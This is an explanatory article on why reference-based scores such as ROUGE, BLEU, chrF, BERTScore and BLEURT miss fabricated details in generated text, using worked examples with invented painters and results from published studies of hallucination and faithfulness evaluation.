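# Why ROUGE and BLEURT miss unfaithful generated text, and what human checks against the source add

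## Source, reference and output: what is compared with what

Table-to-text generation is the automatic writing of a sentence or short passage that reports a table's contents. It is part of data-to-text generation, which also covers input such as time series, charts and knowledge graphs (stores of linked facts) and typically produces weather forecasts, match reports and short biographies. Neural networks, lately large language models, have mostly replaced systems that programmers built from rules and templates. They produce fluent text but also add details that the data do not contain. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) cites a 2024 test by Kasner and Dušek in which 76 to 86% of the texts from several small open models had at least one factual or semantic error, although the texts generally read well.

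Researchers mostly grade such text with automatic scores. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that a generated text shares with a human-written one. BLEURT is a neural network that estimates how close the two texts are in meaning. Neither takes the table as input, so a fabricated birthplace or date can leave both scores almost unchanged.

### A four-line table

Here is an invented table about an invented painter.

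| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Ana Quispe |
| Birthplace | Lima |
| Birth year | 1950 |
| Occupation | painter |

The table is the source, the data that the text is supposed to report. A person describing it in a sentence might write "Ana Quispe, born in Lima in 1950, is a painter." That sentence is the reference. A system given the same table produces "Ana Quispe is a painter born in Lima in 1950", which is the output.

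ROUGE and BLEURT only measure how similar the output is to the reference. Testing faithfulness requires comparing the output with the source, because an output is faithful if it contains only what the source supports. Testing factuality requires comparing the output with the world, since the source table can itself be wrong.

To distinguish these, suppose that whoever filled in the table mistyped Quispe's birth year, which is really 1952, and left out that Quispe trained in Paris.

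| Output | Wording close to the reference? | Faithful to the table? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Quispe is a painter born in Lima in 1950. | yes | yes | no |
| Ana Quispe is a painter born in Lima who trained in Paris. | fairly | no | yes |
| Ana Quispe is a painter born in Cusco in 1950. | yes | no | no |
| Lima is where Ana Quispe, who paints for a living, came into the world; the year was 1950. | no | yes | no |

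The plain sentence with 1950 is faithful but false, because the system repeated a mistake in the table. The Paris sentence is unfaithful even though it is true, because Paris can't be inferred from those four lines. The Cusco sentence has one wrong word but otherwise matches the reference about as well as the faithful output does.

A real case of true but unfaithful text comes from news summarization, where the source is an article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC story about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election. One system's summary had "2016" in it all the same, which was correct. (The same summary renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the Labour nomination, so it was hardly a success.)

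Maynez and colleagues think a true addition should not count as an error, at least in summaries, where a writer's background knowledge can improve the text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) takes a similar view. But when Maynez and colleagues had annotators look up the claims that went beyond the articles, over 90% were wrong. Those claims came from 2020 systems, and newer models encode more facts. There is also a practical reason to judge faithfulness separately from factuality: annotators needed only the article to judge faithfulness, but needed Wikipedia and Google Search as well to judge factuality. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) do not assess factuality. Their annotators decide whether a statement holds "according to" the source, and the quality of the source is left to a separate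 measurement.

### Contradicted content and added content

Cusco and Paris are different kinds of mistake. Cusco contradicts the birthplace in the table. Paris doesn't contradict anything, because the table has no entry about training, but the system added it anyway. Many papers call both hallucination.

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, sorts such cases by asking what follows logically from what. The example there is a cheap Italian restaurant, which a system might describe as "veggie" (added) or as "Norwegian" (contradicted). Applied to the painter, the scheme gives this:

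| Output | Does it follow from the table? | Does the table follow from it? | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a painter born in Lima in 1950 | yes | yes | match |
| a painter | yes | no | omission |
| a painter born in Lima in 1950 who trained in Paris | no | yes | addition |
| a painter who trained in Paris | no | no | addition and omission |
| a painter born in Cusco in 1950 | no, the table rules it out | no | contradiction |

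Truth plays no part in any of this, as van Deemter points out.

An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, makes nearly the same distinction. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic when the system garbles material from the source, and extrinsic when the material comes from somewhere else. Others define intrinsic hallucination as contradiction of the source. This causes some confusion, because the two definitions can classify the same error differently. For example, one summary of the London article called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Khan and the mayoralty both appear in the article, so for Maynez and colleagues the error is intrinsic. But they object only that the article does not confirm that Khan had held the office, so under a contradiction test the phrase is an addition. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still sorts errors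 with these terms, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses.

The logical scheme also has borderline cases. Given the mention of Lima in the table, Quispe almost certainly speaks Spanish, but this does not strictly follow. Van Deemter met the same problem in a pilot study of advertisements, where some additions were very likely true given the data, and leaves open whether they are hallucinations.

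### Why scores came to use a reference

The model for scores of this kind is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues designed at IBM for machine translation (*BLEU*, 2002). Human evaluation of translations took weeks or months and required labour that could not be reused, while developers were changing their systems daily and needed to know which changes helped. Papineni and colleagues assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional one, and had a program measure the closeness. Once somebody has paid for the references, the program can score any number of outputs without annotators, and it gives the same output the same score every time. ROUGE brought the approach to summarization in 2004, and when Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam surveyed the field in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), almost all the common scores relied on comparison with references.

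Comparing an output with a reference is reasonable for translation. A professional translation contains the content of the original, so an output that resembles the translation will usually resemble the original too. Papineni and colleagues expected that others could adapt BLEU to summarization and similar tasks, and researchers who generated text from tables did adopt it. In *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016) reported their system's success as a gain of nearly 15 BLEU points over a template-based model.

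The WikiBio dataset pairs 728,321 infoboxes (the fact tables beside Wikipedia biographies) with the first sentence of each article. A program made the pairs. The Wikipedia editors who wrote the sentences were introducing a person and didn't have to limit themselves to facts in the infobox.

A WikiBio reference may contain facts that its table lacks, so an output's agreement with the reference is much weaker evidence that it is faithful to the table. One alternative is to evaluate without references. Song and colleagues work with weather data, ice hockey games, phone specifications and other material for which no reference texts exist, and have two language models check each output for errors.

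### How researchers test a score

A ROUGE score of 0.4 means little by itself. To test a metric like ROUGE, researchers collect human ratings of the same outputs and calculate the correlation between the ratings and the metric's scores. A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

There are two ways to do this, and the results can be very different. Suppose N systems each describe M tables. Let $a_{ij}$ be the automatic score for the output of system *i* on table *j*, and $h_{ij}$ the human rating of the same output. Write $\bar a_i$ and $\bar h_i$ for the averages of system *i* over all M tables. The system-level correlation, as Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, define it, is

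$$r_{\text{sys}} = \operatorname{corr}\big[(\bar a_1, \dots, \bar a_N),\ (\bar h_1, \dots, \bar h_N)\big]$$

and the segment-level correlation (they call it summary-level) is

$$r_{\text{seg}} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_M}{M}, \qquad c_j = \operatorname{corr}\big[(a_{1j}, \dots, a_{Nj}),\ (h_{1j}, \dots, h_{Nj})\big]$$

For the system-level correlation, one averages the scores and ratings for each system, then correlates the N resulting pairs. For the segment-level correlation, one correlates the scores and ratings of the outputs for each table separately, then averages the results. Some papers instead pool all the individual outputs and calculate a single correlation. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), which studies models that fill gaps in stories, still uses the system-level and segment-level formulas.

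An automatic score can have a high system-level correlation with human ratings even when its segment-level correlation is near zero. Suppose true quality has variance *v* across systems. The automatic score of a single output is its system's quality plus an error. The human rating is the system's quality plus a deviation, because a system that usually gets birthplaces right will sometimes get one wrong. If the errors and deviations are independent of each other, each with variance *s*, the correlation is roughly *v*/(*v* + *s*) for single outputs and *v*/(*v* + *s*/*M*) for averages over *M* outputs. With *v* = 1, *s* = 19 and *M* = 1,000, the correlation is 0.05 for single outputs and 0.98 for systems. Such a score ranks the systems almost perfectly but is nearly useless for finding the biography with the wrong birthplace.

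Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that BLEU makes errors on individual sentences and works by averaging them out; in their words, "quantity leads to quality". They tested it on five sets of translations from Chinese, three by commercial programs and two by people. Its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers and 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers. Both correlations rest on only five points. The English speakers rated only readability and fluency, so the 0.99 is no evidence that BLEU measures fidelity to the original.

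Later results for translation into English seem to fit the arithmetic. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, gives BLEU's correlations as above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for segments. *DiffScore* (2026) reports segment-level Kendall correlations, which depend only on how a score orders pairs of outputs, for translations from seven languages. BLEU averages 0.219. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest word sequence two texts have in common, averages 0.196, and its correlation for German is only 0.005.

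Data-to-text results are less clear. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) examined outputs for WebNLG, a dataset of small knowledge graphs with human-written descriptions. At system level, the only statistically significant correlation between an automatic score and a human rating was between METEOR (an overlap score that also accepts synonyms) and ratings of whether the text conveyed the right content. At sentence level, where there are many more data points, every correlation was significant. METEOR's correlation with the content ratings was again the highest, at 0.73, and the others between automatic scores and human ratings were moderate, from 0.49 to 0.59.

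Even a high system-level correlation depends on which systems are compared. If they range from terrible to excellent, *v* is large and almost any score will rank them properly. If *v* were a hundred times smaller in the example above, the system-level correlation would fall from 0.98 to 0.34. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) used real data to estimate ROUGE's correlation with human judgment. When they counted only pairs of summarization systems whose scores differed by the small margins usual in practice, their best estimate was near 0.

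Averaging also removes only random error. Papineni and colleagues relied on BLEU treating all systems alike, so that its errors would cancel when systems were compared, but they do not always cancel. Wei notes that BLEU correlates poorly with human judgment for rule-based translation systems, and that published correlations rose when researchers left those systems out. If one table-to-text system regularly invents plausible details in the style of the references, a bigger test set will not correct its score.

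A metric's correlation with human ratings of "overall quality" doesn't show whether it measures faithfulness, and few of the early studies had people rate faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues did, with three annotators for each summary of 500 BBC articles. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, had a correlation of 0.197 with the annotators' faithfulness judgments, and ROUGE-L had 0.162. A classifier that estimated whether the summary followed from the article, without using a reference, reached 0.431. But a summary that just copies the article's first sentence can score well on this classifier, because that sentence follows from the article, so Maynez and colleagues advise using such a check together with ROUGE.

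## How ROUGE and BLEU count words, and how a false detail passes

Chin-Yew Lin designed ROUGE, a family of scores. ROUGE-N compares the n-grams (runs of N consecutive words) in two texts. ROUGE-2, for example, compares pairs of neighbouring words. Researchers use ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 most, according to *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020).

A program lists the n-grams of the output and of the reference and counts the matches. If an n-gram occurs more often in one text than in the other, the smaller count applies, so a system can't gain by repeating a word. With *m* matches, *a* n-grams in the output and *b* in the reference, precision, recall and F are

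$$P = \frac{m}{a}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{b}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

Precision is the share of the output that also appears in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that also appears in the output. F is high only if both are high, and papers usually report it as the ROUGE score.

ROUGE-L uses the same formulas, but *m* is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words stand between them. Here *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two texts in words.

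BLEU has no recall. It combines the precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$ for runs of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

where *c* is the length of the output and *r* that of the reference. Without the factor *B*, a system could score well by producing two or three safe words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, a companion to their main BLEU paper, explain why they did not use recall. They wanted to compare a translation with several references at once, and a good translation uses only one of the wordings that the references offer.

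chrF, which Maja Popović proposed in 2015, is an F score over runs of characters, usually up to six, with more weight on recall. A wrong word ending therefore costs less than a wrong word. It has lasted well: Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, describe chrF as still in wide use for comparing translation systems, although newer scores have overtaken it in tests against human ratings.

### Lima and Quito

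Take another invented painter, Ana Ruiz, whose table lists Lima as the birthplace, 1950 as the birth year and painter as the occupation. In lower case and without punctuation, the texts are:

- Reference: "ana ruiz was born in lima in 1950 and worked as a painter"
- False output: "ana ruiz was born in quito in 1950 and worked as a painter"
- Faithful output: "ana ruiz a painter was born in lima in 1950"

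The reference has 13 words, so it has 12 pairs of neighbouring words. The false output also has 13 words, and 12 of them match, so precision, recall and F on ROUGE-1 are all 12/13, or 0.92. Replacing "lima" with "quito" changes two pairs ("in lima" and "lima in"). The other 10 of 12 match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.83. The 12 matching words are in the same order in both texts, so ROUGE-L is also 0.92.

All 10 words of the faithful output occur in the reference, so its precision is 10/10. Its recall is 10/13, and its F on ROUGE-1 is 20/23, or 0.87. Seven of its nine word pairs match, all except "ruiz a" and "painter was", so its F on ROUGE-2 is 14/21, or 0.67. For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is the eight words "ana ruiz was born in lima in 1950", which gives an F of 16/23, or 0.70. It leaves out "a painter" because those words come earlier in the output than in the reference.

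| Score | False output (Quito) | Faithful output |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| BLEU | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| chrF | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The false sentence scores higher than the faithful one on all five measures. The gap is widest for BLEU, partly because the faithful sentence is three words shorter than the reference, so *B* cuts its score by a quarter.

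### Why the wrong city costs so little

Suppose an output is identical to a reference of *n* words except for one word, and the substitute occurs nowhere in the reference. Then *n* − 1 of the *n* words match, and

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \text{ROUGE-L} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The wrong word belongs to at most two of the *n* − 1 pairs (only one if it opens or closes the text), so

$$\text{ROUGE-2} \ge 1 - \frac{2}{n-1}$$

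In a 13-word text, the false birthplace lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.08 and ROUGE-2 by 0.17. At 50 words the drops are 0.02 and 0.04, and at 200 words they are 0.005 and 0.01. The drops shrink because a longer text contains more correct words. Kim and colleagues report something similar for chrF in translation, where corrupted content is harder to detect in longer segments.

BLEU drops more, since a single wrong word can spoil up to four of the four-word runs. But a harmless change lowers it just as much. A sentence that keeps Lima but says "practised as a painter" instead of "worked as a painter" gets the same ROUGE and BLEU scores as the one with Quito, because the formulas don't account for which word changed. *Asking and Answering Questions* likewise criticises n-gram scores in general for weighting every part of the text equally, although a few n-grams carry most of the content, and notes that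 high overlap elsewhere can hide a small factual change.

One could give names more weight. BLEU's designers tested it alongside a score that counts only names, the Named Entity translation Evaluator. Human annotators mark the names in the reference, and a program then looks for each one in the output. The missing "Lima" would lower this score. However, the program requires near-identical spelling, and even professional translators matched each other's names only about 80% of the time for French and Spanish, and around 60% for Arabic and Chinese. It also looks only for names in the reference, so a system could add any number of invented ones without lowering its score.

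### Added facts

Recall can also miss a false detail. Suppose the output repeats the whole reference and adds two words: "ana ruiz was born in lima in 1950 and worked as a painter in paris". Nothing in the table supports Paris, but the output still contains all 13 words of the reference, so recall is a perfect 13/13. It would stay perfect if the system also invented a marriage and three exhibitions. This matters for ROUGE, which stands for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", because a study that reports only recall will miss every fabrication of this kind.

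Precision falls to 13/15 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which makes F 26/28, or 0.93, and F on ROUGE-2 is 0.92. Both scores are still higher than those of the faithful output in the table.

Precision compares the output only with the reference, so mentioning Paris lowers it whether or not the source supports that detail. If the table had a fifth line giving Arequipa as Ruiz's place of work, and the writer of the reference left it out, an output ending "a painter in arequipa" would be faithful and more complete than the reference. It would still get exactly the same scores as the Paris sentence. A developer who tunes a system for higher precision may therefore only be discouraging it from mentioning facts that reference writers tended to skip.

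### Averaging over a test set

Researchers average ROUGE over a test set and rarely look at the score of one sentence. BLEU adds up the matches in all the sentences before dividing, which gives what Papineni and colleagues call a "word-weighted average". Either way, an error lowers the score in proportion to how often it occurs. If a system gets the birthplace wrong in 1% of 13-word sentences and is otherwise perfect, ROUGE-1 drops by 0.0008. Papers often give ROUGE on a scale of 100 with one decimal, where this would be a change from 100.0 to 99.9.

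Differences in wording can easily lower ROUGE-L more than a false detail does. A system that copies the reference but gets the birthplace wrong in every output has an average ROUGE-L of 0.92. A system that never makes a mistake but uses the word order of the faithful output in a quarter of its sentences has the same average.

In *R2D2*, Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect in an experiment with real text. They used FeTaQA, a dataset of questions about tables with full-sentence answers written by people, and falsified the reference answers by replacing one name or other entity with a wrong one. In a sentence about the Assyrian king Sargon, for instance, they replaced his successor with another king from the same column of the table. They then scored mixtures of true and falsified sentences against the original references. For comparison, they ran an entailment classifier,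 a model that decides whether a sentence follows from the table.

| Falsified sentences | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU | Judged to follow from the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86% |
| 25% | 97.6 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 73% |
| 50% | 95.3 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 61% |
| 75% | 92.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 49% |
| 100% | 90.5 | 85.1 | 84.4 | 36% |

ROUGE-1 stayed above 90 even with the whole set falsified. The loss was about as large as expected, since replacing a two-word name in the middle of a 21-word sentence lowers ROUGE-1 by 9.5 points and ROUGE-2 by 15.

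Nan and colleagues read the table more favorably, pointing out that most of the scores do reflect the degree of unfaithfulness, and every column does fall steadily. But in this test the falsified entity is the only difference between the output and the reference. No real system reproduces the references word for word, and once the wording varies too, a drop of two points could mean that a quarter of the sentences are false or that the system uses a different word order. The classifier wrongly rejected 14% of the unaltered human answers, but its score fell by 50 points where ROUGE-1 fell by less than 10.

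### Several references

The usual remedy, which does help, is to collect more than one reference per table. ROUGE then typically takes the score against the best-matching reference. If a second person had described Ana Ruiz in exactly the words of the faithful output, that output would score 1.00 on every metric and the Quito output would drop to second place.

Adding references helps only with wordings that somebody has written down, though. With both references available, the equally faithful "born in 1950 ana ruiz of lima is a painter" scores at best 0.80 on ROUGE-1, 0.44 on ROUGE-2 and 0.43 on ROUGE-L, while the Quito sentence keeps its 0.92, 0.83 and 0.92. More references can never lower the Quito sentence's scores, because the program takes the best match, so they cannot increase the penalty for the wrong city.

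With BLEU, adding a second reference can reduce the penalty for a false detail, because an n-gram counts as a match if any reference contains it. Suppose Ruiz's table also lists Quito as the current residence, and a second reference accurately reads "ana ruiz is a painter born in lima who now lives in quito" (13 words). The false output's "quito" and "in quito" then count as matches, and its BLEU rises from 0.76 to 0.80. Both references are faithful to the table, but the output combines their words into a false statement. BLEU reflects this only if the error breaks up a longer run of words.

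References are also expensive, and *Asking and Answering Questions* notes that many datasets have just one per input, which it calls "woefully inadequate". Gehrmann and colleagues doubt that any limited number of references could cover the possible good outputs, especially for open-ended tasks. New references also introduce new errors. Kim and colleagues examined annotations from the yearly WMT translation competitions of 2022 to 2024, in which experts marked errors in the human translations too. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the human reference segments contained at least one error.

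Kim and colleagues also tried the Lima–Quito substitution in the references, using GPT-5.5 to replace names while leaving the machine translations unchanged. They report that chrF rose in 98% of segments, and by 43 points out of 100 on average. It is hard to believe that the names caused this, because replacing a name in the reference can remove matches with an unchanged translation but can hardly add that many. Most likely the model also changed other wording, or the references differed in some other way, so the result is weak evidence about how a wrong name affects chrF.

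### A ROUGE threshold as a test for hallucination

Some researchers have gone further and used ROUGE to label individual answers as correct or hallucinated. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice in question answering, where ROUGE compares each answer with a short reference answer that the dataset treats as correct. No table or document is involved, so the study concerns factual correctness and not faithfulness to a source. But it still tests ROUGE on single texts, where the score's errors can't average out.

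They used a rule from earlier work that counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L against the reference answer is at least 0.3, and as a hallucination otherwise. As an alternative, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as a judge. It was given the question, the reference answer and the output, and labelled the output correct, incorrect or a refusal. They counted refusals as hallucinations.

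To compare both with human judgments, they took 200 answers from the language model Mistral 7B to Google search questions in the dataset NQ-Open. Three annotators labelled each answer, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Labels compared with the human ones | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L with threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 |
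| Model judge | 0.736 | 0.957 |

Precision here is the share of answers labelled as hallucinations that the annotators also considered wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that received the label. ROUGE caught nearly all the wrong answers, but the annotators did not consider six in ten of the answers it labelled as hallucinations to be wrong. One passage of the paper says that ROUGE has high precision but misses hallucinations, while the abstract and the results table show the reverse. The sample makes ROUGE look worse than it normally is, because Janiak and colleagues chose many cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Over all the answers to three datasets, with the judge's labels as the standard, the precision of ROUGE was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures depend on the reliability of the judge, which needs to be examined separately.

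The formula that passes bad answers in the Quito problem also fails good ones. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reference answer was "1813". One word in 12 matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and F is 0.15, which the rule counts as a hallucination. If the reference answer is a single word and the reply contains it once among *k* words, F is 2/(*k* + 1). This is below 0.3 when *k* is six or more, so every such reply of at least six words fails, however accurate. Janiak and colleagues found that correct but wordy answers were the most common kind of error. False details can also pass, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference answer "24 episodes".

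Mistral's measured accuracy on the NQ-Open questions was 7.8% by the ROUGE rule and 39.0% by the judge's labels. The gap depends heavily on answer style. Llama scored 28.1% by ROUGE and 29.2% by the judge when its prompt included five examples of short answers.

These labels matter because other researchers had used them to evaluate hallucination detectors, methods that estimate from a model's own behaviour whether an answer is wrong. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gets 0.5. Janiak and colleagues calculated it once with the ROUGE labels and once with the judge's. These are the values for Mistral on NQ-Open, without examples in the prompt:

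| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies over repeated answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states vary over repeated answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, which divides the difference by the *lower* figure. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%, the worst among the published methods. For Llama, averaged over the three datasets, Eigenscore fell from 0.763 to 0.686, while perplexity and semantic entropy rose by about 0.01. The damage to earlier results is therefore uneven, and severe mainly where the model gave long answers.

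This happens because the ROUGE rule marks long answers as wrong, so a detector that only counts words will agree with it. As the answer-length row shows, counting words beat all three published methods on these questions under the ROUGE labels. Eigenscore correlates closely with answer length (0.89 for Mistral), so much of its apparent success at detecting hallucinations probably came from detecting long answers.

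## How BLEURT learns similarity, and which errors it overlooks

ROUGE penalizes changing "worked as a painter" to "practised as a painter" as much as changing "Lima" to "Quito". BERTScore and BLEURT, both published in 2020, are attempts to do better. They compare vectors, lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent words in context, so a synonym can count as nearly a match.

Both scores use BERT, a network that Google released in 2018. It was trained to guess words hidden in ordinary sentences, so words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors. Near-synonyms such as "worked" and "practised" fit many of the same gaps, but so do different cities, such as "Lima" and "Quito", and different years, such as 1950 and 1952.

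### BERTScore: partial credit for similar words

To compute BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, a program runs BERT on the two texts separately and obtains a vector for each word (strictly, for each token, which may be only part of a word). Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors of the reference and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ those of the output, all scaled to length 1. The product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is then the cosine similarity of two words, which is 1 if their vectors are identical. Precision and recall, which F combines as it does for ROUGE, are

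$$P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_i \; x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \; x_i \cdot y_j$$

Each word's score is its similarity to the closest match in the other text. ROUGE-1 is roughly the special case in which identical words have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0.

Take the 13-word reference "ana ruiz was born in lima in 1950 and worked as a painter" again, and an output that differs from it in one word. Suppose that the two differing words have a similarity of *s* and that the other 12 vectors stay the same (in reality they shift a little with the context). Then

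$$P = R = F = 1 - \frac{1 - s}{13}$$

With *s* = 0.8, a made-up but plausible value, F is 0.985, whereas ROUGE-1 is 0.92. This is an improvement if the new word is "practised", but if it is "quito", the false birthplace lowers the score by only a fifth as much as it does with ROUGE-1. The faithful output "ana ruiz a painter was born in lima in 1950" has no exact match for "and", "worked" and "as". If each of these gets 0.5 credit, F is 0.94, and the false sentence still scores higher.

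He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, found cases of this kind in real translations. They used a program to alter sentences word by word and find changes that BERTScore did not penalise. In one sentence, changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. But when they turned these changes into general rules, such as switching pronouns, and applied them to the whole dataset, only some of the altered sentences escaped a penalty.

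### How BLEURT turns two sentences into one number

BLEURT has no matching formula. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, put the reference and the output into BERT together, as a single sequence with a special marker in front. Every layer of the network mixes information between positions, so after 24 layers the vector *v* at the marker's position can depend on how the two sentences differ. A linear layer then turns the 1,024 numbers in *v* into one:

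$$\hat y = w \cdot v + b$$

Here *w* is a list of 1,024 weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both, along with all of BERT's parameters, to minimise the average of $(y - \hat y)^2$, where *y* is the rating people gave the output.

BLEURT processes the reference and the generated sentence together, so it could learn to treat a wrong city as a serious error and a synonym as harmless. Whether it does depends on its training.

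Human ratings are scarce. For the 2017 round of the WMT competition, Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 rated translations to train on. They therefore added a preliminary stage with sentence pairs that nobody had to rate. They took 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions, using three methods:

- They hid up to 15 words and had BERT fill the gaps, which keeps a sentence fluent but can change its facts.
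- They had a program translate the sentence into another language and back, which mostly gives paraphrases, with some natural mistakes.
- They deleted random words from about 30% of the results, to imitate systems that break off or leave things out.

For each pair, BLEURT then had to predict the following signals, all of which a program can compute:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU | shared runs of words |
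| ROUGE | precision, recall and F for shared words |
| BERTScore | precision, recall and F for similar words |
| Back-translation probability | how likely a translation program is to turn one sentence into the other by way of French or German (four values) |
| Entailment | how likely it is that the original implies the altered sentence, contradicts it, or does neither |
| Back-translation flag | whether the altered sentence came from translation or from gap-filling |

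Each signal has its own linear layer on top of *v*. The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum of the prediction errors, averaged over all *M* pairs:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k}\gamma_k\,\ell_k^{(m)}$$

where $\ell_k^{(m)}$ is the error on signal *k* for pair *m* and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that signal.

If the gap-filling turns "born in Lima" into "born in Quito", the ROUGE and BERTScore targets for the pair are high because almost everything matches. The entailment target is "contradicts", provided the classifier that supplies it labels the pair correctly. BLEURT therefore gets some training in telling a contradiction from a paraphrase, as well as in scoring general resemblance.

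The entailment signal also proved useful. When Sellam and colleagues ran the preliminary stage with a single signal at a time, entailment, BERTScore and the back-translation probabilities each improved BLEURT's agreement with human ratings. BLEU and ROUGE made it worse. (They left both in anyway, in case they help on other tasks.)

However, the entailment signal relates an altered sentence to the original sentence, which serves as the reference, and the training includes no tables. The entailment classifier is itself a version of BERT, so it may share BERT's weaknesses. Users of BLEURT also don't see the entailment prediction, only the number $\hat y$ from the layer that Sellam and colleagues later fitted to human ratings.

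### What the human ratings teach

BLEURT does well on the usual test, which is correlation with human ratings. On the 2017 translations into English, its segment-level Kendall correlation averaged 0.625, compared with 0.580 for the recommended version of BERTScore and 0.324 for BLEU. The order was the same on the noisier 2019 ratings, but BLEURT's lead over BERTScore was small (0.338 to 0.320).

BLEURT learns to imitate human ratings, but accounts differ on what the raters were judging. Sellam and colleagues call the 2017 ratings adequacy scores, which should reflect how well a translation conveys the content of the original. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, describe WMT's ratings as a single score for overall quality. They consider this defensible for translation, where fluency and adequacy ratings correlate at 0.69. On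 either account, each translation gets one number, which does not show how much the rater took off for a clumsy phrase and how much for a wrong name.

This may do little harm in translation, because a clumsy translation is often also inaccurate. It is riskier when the source is a table, because a modern system can easily write a fluent sentence with a wrong date in it. Sai and colleagues examined 3,025 rated outputs from the 2020 WebNLG challenge and found a very low correlation between fluency and coverage of the data.

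Sellam and colleagues also tested BLEURT on outputs better than those in its training ratings, by training it on poorly rated translations and testing it on highly rated ones. Without preliminary training on Wikipedia sentences, BLEURT did worse than even BLEU once the quality gap between training and test translations was moderately large. With that training, it did much better and fell behind only in the most extreme setting. But all the scores matched human ratings less closely as the test translations got better. A plausible reason is that good outputs differ only in details, such as whether a birthplace is correct.

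One could train BLEURT on ratings of faithfulness instead. Sellam and colleagues did something close to this with 4,677 sentence pairs from the 2017 WebNLG challenge, fitting separate models to people's ratings of semantics, grammar and fluency. The fully trained BLEURT adapted quickly, and even without any WebNLG ratings it did about as well as BERTScore. A version that skipped both the Wikipedia stage and the translation ratings needed about a third of the data to beat the older scores on most tasks, and it still lagged on semantics when tested on outputs from systems it had not been trained on. But the only human ratings used to train the versions most researchers download were ratings of translations.

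BLEURT also never takes the source as input, a limitation that better ratings would not remove. It might well give "a painter in arequipa" and "a painter in paris" different scores, since the words have different vectors, but the difference can't depend on which city is in the table.

Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) released an updated version, BLEURT-20, with *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*. They replaced BERT with RemBERT, a larger network trained on many languages, and fitted the metric to ratings of translations into English and other languages. Its scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. BLEURT-20 still takes only a reference and an output as inputs, so it also cannot check the output against the source.

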